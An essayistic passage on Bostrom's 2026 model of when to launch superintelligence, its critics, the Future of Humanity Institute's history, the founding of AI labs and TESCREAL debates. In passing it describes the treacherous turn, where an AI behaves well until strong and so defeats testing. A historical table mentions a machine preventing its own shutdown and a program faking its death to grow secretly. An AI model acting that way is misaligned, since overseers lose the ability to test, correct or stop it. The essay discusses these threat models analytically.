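Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers people who think we have no duty to bring future generations into existence. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. If none of us will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years from each person alive, a terrible loss but comparable with other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if some of us might live long enough to benefit, we could miss out by dying either in a catastrophe or of old age first, so someone with this view must weigh speed against safety.

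A simple example shows how much this changes the answer. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would either kill everyone or immediately prevent all further deaths, delaying it by a year means losing about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. The delay saves as many people as it loses if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points, because that also saves 62 million people on average.

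Most of this result comes from leaving out future people. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still be born on Earth. If they all count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point. The calculation also counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as that of a child, which is reasonable only if both would otherwise have lived for centuries. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even figure would fall by half, and it would fall further if doctors could save some of these people without superintelligence.

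### Bostrom's model of timing

After more than two decades, Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People* (2026). He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. By "mundane" he means that he leaves out stranger matters such as simulations and the moral status of digital minds.

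He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

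(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. He gives everyone a constant one in forty chance of dying each year and assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk annually. Take a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and an 80 per cent chance that the launch they missed would have gone well, so waiting also costs them 2 points. The two nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other cases, including these:

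| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

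Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is fast, there is soon little risk left to reduce, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for a small gain in safety.

These delays are probably too short, because most deaths come late in life. Although the average person has 40 years left, only about 0.75 per cent of people will die in the next year, not the 2.5 per cent that a constant death rate would imply. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies the lower rate. Using that rate in the example with a 20 per cent risk, and allowing for today's population growing older, raises the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years.

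The results can also change a lot with people's values. Suppose that the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. In the basic model, people should then launch superintelligence at once. If they care 3 per cent less about each successive year, they should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. If they are slightly averse to gambling with their lives as well, they should wait 4.4 years. Bostrom says that such adjustments do not overturn his basic result, and for many starting points they don't, but in this example they determine whether people should launch at once or wait.

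Bostrom's most useful idea is to pause after an AI system exists but before its full release. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for a few months and fairly quickly for about another year. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to pause at that stage for between a few months and a few years, and it can even be worth hurrying to get there. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that developers should wait longer if the system keeps failing its tests, rather than fix a date. The plan depends on the tests being informative, and his own idea of the treacherous turn, in which a dangerous machine behaves well until it is strong, is a reason to doubt that they would be.

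He also points out that people would choose different dates. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a government that prioritizes the worst off should accept a shorter delay.

### Whose risk is it to take?

The surgery analogy leaves out the patient's consent, which matters a great deal in real surgery. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his thinking about AI, makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would, because most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of universal death for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar criticism on the internet forum LessWrong by saying that one can analyse a patient's options and still leave the decision to the patient.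 That is a fair defence of the analysis, but nobody has yet proposed a practical way for eight billion people to make the decision.

Another problem comes from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so people evidently care about more than the total number of years lived.

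Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom ignores future generations. A critic on LessWrong adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. In fact, under Bostrom's simple model, they should have refused any gamble with less than about a 3 per cent chance of success. But they should have accepted better odds without giving any weight to us, who would never have been born if the gamble had failed.

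Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. Häggström considers this an excuse, and says Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. The change is less sudden than Häggström suggests, since Bostrom had already described the conflict between speed and safety in 2003. But that paper gave both the person-affecting answer and the one that includes future people, while this time he has put off the second analysis and admits he may never do it.

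One LessWrong critic also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for going faster, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The prediction soon came true in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The headline of its summary of the paper ended "so we should go for it", although the line below mentioned slowing down at the very end (Clark, 2026).

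### When to pause, if at all

Bostrom takes no position on any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Like Max More, who opposed the six-month pause proposed in 2023, he fears that less careful countries might carry on and that AI might leap forward when the pause ended. He also fears that the work might move to the military, and that if a pause came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Another of his concerns is that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He told the website UnHerd in 2023 that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI.

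Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He explained in a short statement that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion, that those who paused might fall behind those who didn't, and that medicine and other fields stood to gain too much from AI. Sandberg, who commented on a draft of Bostrom's timing paper, has doubts about inspection but still has more faith in treaties than More does.

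Unlike More and Kurzweil, Bostrom thinks a short, late pause could be very valuable. He would prefer the leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his model. If American and Chinese developers were level, he thinks both countries might agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check. More proposes liability backed by insurance instead of a regulator. This would give companies a reason to test carefully, but each would still have to decide alone whether to test for longer and lose its lead.

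### Wood's third option

All these calculations assume that people must wait for superintelligence to cure ageing. Bostrom accepts that another cure would change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He does not estimate how likely this is.

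David Wood, who argued with More about AI risk in 2023, suggests in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) that people accept more risk from AI when they see no other hope of escaping old age, and that good results against ageing would make them more patient. He often hears the argument that AI might kill us but ageing certainly will. In response, he proposes fighting ageing with existing biotechnology and AI, alongside work on AI safety and selective pauses.

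Wood directs the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation part-time and asks readers to fund its experiments on mice, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The foundation combines treatments that repair different kinds of damage in the body. It aims to at least double the remaining life of ordinary middle-aged mice, which in human terms would mean that people of 50 lived on average to 110 instead of 80. In a first project, from 2023 to 2025, the effects of four treatments added up, but the total fell short of the target. The foundation is now preparing to test eight.

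Wood offers no survey evidence that fear of ageing drives AI developers, and he acknowledges that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries drive them too. Many treatments that work in mice also fail in people. But his proposal is useful even if he is wrong about the psychology, and it resembles the large programme of research on ageing itself that Bostrom called for in his fable. In one of Wood's illustrative forecasts, treatments available by 2040 make older people biologically at least ten years younger. An adult's chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so if everyone received such treatments, deaths from ageing would fall by more than half. To break even, a year's delay to superintelligence would then have to reduce risk by a little over 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.75. However, many forecasters expect general AI well before 2040, so somebody would probably have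 to slow AI down for the treatments to arrive first.

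## What influence did they have on institutions and AI laboratories?

Only governments or the few companies that build the leading systems could slow AI down while medicine catches up. Several founders of those companies had read Kurzweil or Bostrom, or had met an investor through the circle around them. The evidence that this changed anything varies in strength. In some cases the people involved have described the influence themselves. In others we can infer it from citations, joint papers and job histories, and in a few the only evidence is a resemblance between ideas.

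### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford by 2003. He learned through Julian Savulescu that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote about the future, was planning to fund research there. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's first grant was enough to support a few people for three years. According to institute legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors. Ough (2025) repeats the story in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* but could not confirm it, because Martin had died and Bostrom remembered no single turning point.

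Sandberg started work at the Future of Humanity Institute in January 2006. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the staff began mainly with the ethics of human enhancement and sometimes took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Around 2010 they decided that enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. The institute largely dropped enhancement, though it was the subject closest to transhumanism. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*.

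Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, grew up alongside the institute. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early recruits, founded the charity Giving What We Can with the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members give a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. They focused on global poverty at first, but many people in the movement came to think that protecting the long-run future mattered more, a view called longtermism. Bostrom's influence on longtermism is well documented. Sandberg says that ideas passed in both directions, and Ough notes that Hilary Greaves and MacAskill cite "Astronomical Waste" in their main paper defending longtermism.

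Until 2016 about 60 per cent of the institute's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Donors who already shared Bostrom's outlook paid for most of the later growth, so that growth is weak evidence that he had persuaded anyone else.

His colleagues did reach people outside that circle. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set up a programme on AI governance in 2017. It became the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent centre. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, another member of the team, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Their careers are easy to document, but we can't know from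 them what either would have done without working at the institute.

### Two accounts of a closure

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In its final statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg describes this as "gradual suffocation". One administrator counted the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent.

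Oxford has said much less. It said publicly that it regularly considers the best structures for research and recognises the institute's contribution. Bostrom says officials told him that they lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that his 1996 email about race had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The dates partly support the claim about the email, since the freeze began more than two years before he published it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. But the decision on contracts came only months later, so the affair may still have hastened the institute's closure.

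Former staff also blame the institute. Sandberg admits that its members put too little effort into university politics and kept an informal structure after they had outgrown it. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on LessWrong, compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes for colourful fish, and the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

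The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, so the fullest accounts come from people who lost their workplace. Those accounts are evidence of a long administrative quarrel with faults on both sides, but they can't establish why the faculty imposed the freeze.

Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reported that Bostrom left Oxford. He told Ough he had had his "fill of academia", and now describes himself as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is his word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.

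### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already decided to spend his life on superhuman intelligence, after reading Vernor Vinge, when he joined the Extropians' list as a teenager in the mid-1990s. He found readers and opponents there, and Max More was in effect one of the opponents. Yudkowsky thought More's contribution to the 1998 symposium underestimated how different a machine's mind would be from a person's, so he began drafting a long paper on how to design a machine mind. In May 2000, at a Foresight Institute gathering, he discussed starting an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and that July he founded the Singularity Institute. He first wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, but within a few years he had concluded that making one safe was the harder problem.

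In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford. Kurzweil sat on the board of Yudkowsky's institute from 2007 to 2010. In 2008 he also co-founded Singularity University, which offered courses for executives and entrepreneurs and took over the Summit in 2012. Yudkowsky's institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil seems to have brought it fame and an audience more than ideas, because its research came to be based on a fear that he thought exaggerated.

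In November 2006 Bostrom's institute helped start a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote almost daily about reasoning and AI. LessWrong grew out of those posts, and many people who later worked on AI safety first encountered the subject there.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Google

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He told TIME that more than twenty years ago, when he was a software engineer and had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he first put even odds on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He has kept that date, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports the same odds for a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Kurzweil's influence on this forecast is the best-recorded intellectual link between any of the four men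 and a leading laboratory. But Legg describes only how he arrived at the forecast, and it doesn't follow that he would have chosen another career without the book.

DeepMind also found its first major investor, Thiel, through the Summit. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel, who funded the event. In 2010 he gave a talk there on what AI researchers could learn from the brain, with the company's name in the corner of his first slide. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a *New York Times* report, adds that he approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's house and talked about chess, including how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Hassabis turned down interviews for the magazine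 feature, so its account of his motives is second-hand. If it is right, the conference helped DeepMind by giving Hassabis access to an investor, and he need not have taken any of his ideas from the other speakers.

He encountered Bostrom's ideas soon afterwards, if he had not already. In January 2011, when DeepMind already existed, he spoke at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI, where attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

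When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Elon Musk recommended it and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Musk donated £1 million to Bostrom's institute in 2015. Sandberg records that the institute's researchers received $1.8 million that year from the Future of Life Institute, whose grants Musk largely financed. The two figures probably refer largely to the same money.

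Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015. In their letters, the founders gave more prominence to competition with Google than to Bostrom's book. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Bostrom's book may well have made the prospect seem more urgent, but that is an inference from the dates and the founders' praise for it.

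The testimony about Yudkowsky's influence is stronger. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted AI stopped, and had no need to be exact. But he was in a position to know, and his remark connects both laboratories with someone who had learned to argue on More's mailing list.

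Some of the influence came through technical work. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike both spent time at Bostrom's institute before they helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from an AI system, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, then use its scores to train the original system. Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper on the method, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The method began as safety research, and OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano and Leike also had other employers and collaborators, so we can only infer the Oxford institute's share in this from their careers.

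Of the four, Kurzweil has the most direct connection with Google, because he works there. Larry Page, the company's co-founder, hired him in December 2012 as a director of engineering. His team worked on Gmail's suggested replies and on representing the meaning of sentences as numbers. Other Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Kurzweil led a productive team, but nothing in the public record shows that he set the company's direction.

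### More's legacy and effective accelerationism

Max More influenced institutions mostly through other people. When the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, its members had already moved to better-funded organisations. More went on to run Alcor, a cryonics organisation that others had founded in the 1970s. In 2014 Alcor preserved Hal Finney, the programmer from the early extropian magazine, by then known for receiving the first bitcoin payment.

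Some journalists see More's ideas in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible and oppose most attempts to restrain them. Like the extropians, they want unlimited growth and expansion into space, trust markets and dislike central control.

The founders of e/acc acknowledge much less influence than this. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and a pseudonymous colleague set out its principles in 2022. They argued from thermodynamics that nature favours forms of life that capture and use more energy. They contrasted their view with transhumanism because e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. The contrast is strange, since transhumanists have hoped for decades to run their minds on computers. The physics also differs, as extropians named themselves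 after the opposite of entropy, whereas e/acc's founders rely on a theory that life spreads because it produces entropy faster. But Verdon named his company Extropic, so the extropians may have influenced him more than he has said.

The investor Marc Andreessen was more explicit about his influences in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He quoted Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and listed him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with Verdon's pseudonym. More is not on the list, and his influence on this movement remains a guess based on resemblance. Andreessen treated Bostrom's best-known idea, "existential risk", as an enemy, including it among the names of a campaign to demoralise society.

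### Would it have happened anyway?

People had worried about intelligent machines for more than a century before any of the four wrote about them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, listed the early ideas up to 1993 and concluded that they had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". He was running the Singularity Institute at the time and had every reason to stress its originality, which makes his conclusion more credible. Several of his examples anticipate arguments that now usually carry Bostrom's name:

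| Year | Author | Early idea | Later counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, novelist | Machines will replace us as the dominant beings, so we should destroy them all | Joy's relinquishment, in a much milder form |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, mathematician | Thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and we should expect them to take control | Bostrom's takeoff |
| 1966 | Cade, science writer | Rival nations will hand decisions to machines until one authority rules the Earth | A decisive strategic advantage |
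| 1970 | I. J. Good, statistician | A machine could stop us from switching it off by choosing and replacing its operators, so we must watch its motives | Bostrom's doubts about confining a superintelligence |
| 1977 | Thomas Ryan, novelist | A program seeks survival and resources, then fakes its own death to grow in secret | Instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, roboticist | AI threatens us, but we may need it against other dangers | Bostrom's wish in 2002 for superintelligence before nanotechnology |

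Muehlhauser's most important omission may be Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In 1960, four decades before the paperclip example, Wiener made the same point in *Science* when he warned that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

But these warnings did not produce organisations. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the effects of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but nobody founded it. The Singularity Institute opened thirty years after his proposal and Bostrom's institute thirty-five, and both lasted long enough to train people and attract money. Building them took more persistence than originality, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky's predecessors had not done it.

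Researchers have also come to similar concerns through their own work. Stuart Russell discussed what would happen if AI succeeded as a field in the 1995 first edition of the standard AI textbook, which he co-wrote, and he often cites Wiener. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", about ordinary learning systems that damage their surroundings or find ways to earn a reward without doing the task. They cited *Superintelligence* as an example of extreme scenarios, which they said were not needed to take accidents seriously.

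*The New Yorker* reported in 2015 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had met Bostrom at the Royal Society. Bostrom asked why he continued his research if he was so pessimistic about its uses, and Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Although Bostrom's arguments had been available to him for years, he explained that the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind.

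However, these researchers were not fully independent of the four men. Russell gave the keynote address at a conference that Bostrom's institute hosted in 2013, and Christiano had spent time at the institute. By 2016 anyone who wrote about AI safety knew of Bostrom's book, even if they mentioned it only to set it aside. We therefore can't use the researchers' agreement to judge what would have happened without Bostrom.

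If none of the four had ever published anything, engineers would still have had the graphics chips, large data sets and neural networks behind the advances since 2012, so powerful AI would probably have arrived at roughly the same time. DeepMind's founding would have been less certain. Hassabis was a determined founder and might have found another backer, but in 2010 few investors would put money into a company that promised general AI. If he had failed, or had started later with less money, Google would not have bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman and Musk would have had less reason to start a rival.

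The study of AI risk would probably have suffered more. Ough thinks that without Bostrom's institute people would still have developed AI governance and eventually considered whether machines might be conscious, but they would have noticed the threat from rogue and misused AI more slowly and had fewer experts to deal with it. This seems right, since systems that misbehave in public were bound to attract researchers. But the evidence fits a delay of either two years or fifteen, and most of it comes from people who took part and have reason to think their work mattered.

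## Did the subject's transhumanist origins distort it?

Several of the people who made human extinction an academic subject were transhumanists first. Three of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk depend on a view about what humanity should become. Critics argue that the field inherited this view and that it still affects which dangers researchers study and what they advise governments to do.

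### Whose values define a catastrophe?

The most detailed criticism came from Carla Zoe Cremer, a former researcher at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. This approach combines transhumanism with two ethical views. Total utilitarianism holds that a world is better the more well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves it. Strong longtermism holds that we should often choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

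Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism. Total utilitarians must be rarer still, since utilitarianism is only one kind of consequentialism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to a small group using it to advise governments about risks that everyone bears, because which risks seem worth taking depends on one's values. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, for example, when other people are worried about faster progress.

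A defender could say that the first campaigners against slavery did not represent majority opinion either. That is a good defence of arguing publicly for an unusual view, but a weaker one of building the view into a technical term, where readers may not notice it. For example, Cremer and Kemp point out that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction.

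They also object that Bostrom's definition makes a nuclear war that kills everyone morally equivalent to a billion years in which people live fairly and sustainably without major new technology. The definition does put both futures in one category, but that doesn't imply they are equally bad. The objection does hold against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an okay outcome. Neither future counts as okay under that rule, so it gives no reason to prefer the billion peaceful years to the war.

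Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition to Ord's later one in one respect. Bostrom's readers can see that he values posthumanity, and can disagree with him. Ord speaks only of "humanity's longterm potential", and suggests that we should first make ourselves safe and then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect a potential without some idea of what it includes. Ord could answer that a safe humanity keeps its options open, which Bostrom also recommended in 2013, but choosing some options closes others. A government that sets up permanent mass surveillance to prevent a catastrophe has chosen between futures before the Long Reflection has taken place.

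Their remedy is to study the likelihood of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the question of which futures would be good. This seems workable. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews what could cause human extinction and how likely it is, and treats existential risk as a related but different idea. He used to be on the senior staff of Bostrom's institute, so researchers with that background can make the separation too.

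### Which kinds of extinction would they regret?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, doubts that transhumanists mean the same thing by "human extinction" as everyone else. In a 2023 article for Salon, Torres defines terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, and final extinction as its permanent disappearance without successors. In normative extinction, there are successors but they lack something important, such as consciousness. Most people who fear extinction are thinking of the terminal kind, but Torres argues that a transhumanist could accept it as long as the right successors took our place.

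Torres (2025) argues in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Bostrom's 2013 use of "humanity" would cover even a superintelligence that had killed us all. Torres is right about the wording, but it is a poor guide to what Bostrom would regret, since he counted both our extinction by a superintelligence and a civilisation of unconscious machines as existential catastrophes.

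A peaceful case shows the difference between the two sides more clearly. Suppose that over two centuries everybody freely chose to become posthuman, and nobody suffered or died early because of it. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, and all four men would probably call the result a success. Would it be bad? Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) lists this distinction first among the subject's main ideas. People with what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is bad only if the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. Those with a further-loss view think our absence would be bad as well, perhaps because of the happiness or science that would never exist. Pro-extinctionists think our absence would be an improvement.

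With some qualifications, Torres holds an equivalence view. On that view the peaceful ending would hardly be bad, so Torres cannot object to it merely because the species would disappear. Torres can still object that it would not happen peacefully. Eight billion people would not all consent, and companies racing to build better minds would not wait for them. If people refused, morphological freedom would protect them from force, but not from the kind of competition Bostrom described in 2004.

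Torres suggests that one might even call transhumanism pro-extinctionist. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) rejects a similar comparison between transhumanism and antihumanism as a "false symmetry". He edited a book with Bostrom, so he is hardly neutral, but wanting people to become something else is different from wanting them gone. Confusion about terms extends well beyond transhumanists. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means in debates about extinction. Fanciullo points out in *Why prevent human extinction?* that even those who agree extinction would be very bad disagree about why.

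### Genocide and the dung beetle

In 2013 Bostrom searched a database of academic papers and found about 900 on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. In the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods report that they repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. They conclude that human extinction seemed neglected partly because Bostrom had searched for his own terms. They found no sign that he had read what Indigenous writers say about surviving genocide. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, whom they quote, writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse and forced relocation that others now fear from climate change.

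They also think genocide should count as an existential risk. Following Hannah Arendt, they argue that its perpetrators want to permanently change what it is to be human by removing some ways of living from the Earth. But Bostrom sets global disasters apart because nobody would be left to learn from them, and that reason is sound whatever one thinks of his tone. Leaving genocide out of the category doesn't have to imply that it matters less.

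Bostrom's tone does invite the criticism. In 2013 he printed a graph of world population and remarked that two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. Although the graph shows that the total population recovered, it cannot show that the peoples who were destroyed recovered, or that the governments and ideologies responsible have become less dangerous.

The complaint about neglected scholarship is the stronger of the two, and it holds even if we accept Bostrom's definition. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction, and in 2013 he said that totalitarianism needed more research. Historians of genocide know a great deal about how officials persuade ordinary people to take part in mass killing and why other countries fail to stop it. Most of their 7,166 papers will be irrelevant to human extinction, but some are surely relevant to those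 two dangers.

Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about climate change. They say researchers keep asking whether a hazard could kill everyone by itself. This favours AI, where people can imagine every step to extinction, over climate change, which is much better understood but would mostly make societies more vulnerable to other shocks. They would rather ask how much each process raises the overall chance of extinction. That is a better question, and transhumanists have no special reason to avoid it. Sandberg's work on layers of defence already covers part of it, since a country that loses its harvests becomes less resilient.

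### Seven movements in one acronym

The best-known attack, a broader one, is a 2024 paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru about why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, explains that they trace much of the motive to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon and want to influence how it arrives. Cosmists want to spread through space and remake intelligent life. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it both took their ideas from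 these movements.

Much of this is right as a history of who knew whom. The same few hundred people subscribed to More's mailing list, attended the Singularity Summits and later worked on AI safety. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile reply, Brennan agrees that the people under the label share some premises. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

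A person's transhumanism doesn't determine their position on AI. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop superintelligence, while Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. David Wood, who has also disputed More's view of AI risk, objects to the TESCREAL label in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*. He calls himself a transhumanist but rejects longtermism, and his worries about catastrophe are for people alive now. He compares using the acronym to blaming every atheist for Stalin. He proposes his own acronym, CASHAP, for attitudes he does consider harmful, but adds that they need not go together. Even Grba (2025), who thinks very little of the whole field, says in *Insidious Imaginaries* that existential risk studies and effective altruism are "not monolithic".

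Someone who knew only that all four men were transhumanists would misjudge at least one of them on each of three points. Torres associates the bundle with sacrificing present people for future ones. Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2013 support that, but his 2026 paper counts only people now alive, and More objects to stopping AI mainly because living people will die of old age. Another feature of the bundle is a supposed duty to become posthuman, which Sandberg thinks conflicts with morphological freedom. Bostrom has also considered worldwide surveillance, which More regards as a threat in itself.

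Max More has complained for years that transhumanism is misrepresented. His latest essay on this, "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism" (September 2025), replied to the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, not to Torres or Gebru. In an interview on Racket News the day before, Kheriaty had described a path from "entry-level transhumanism" to "much more radical attempts to remake human nature", with gene editing for a longer life as one of the steps. Transhumanists can hardly object to the idea of such a path, because Bostrom and Sandberg described one themselves when they put coffee and genetic changes in the same category, but they disagree with Kheriaty about whether it leads somewhere bad.

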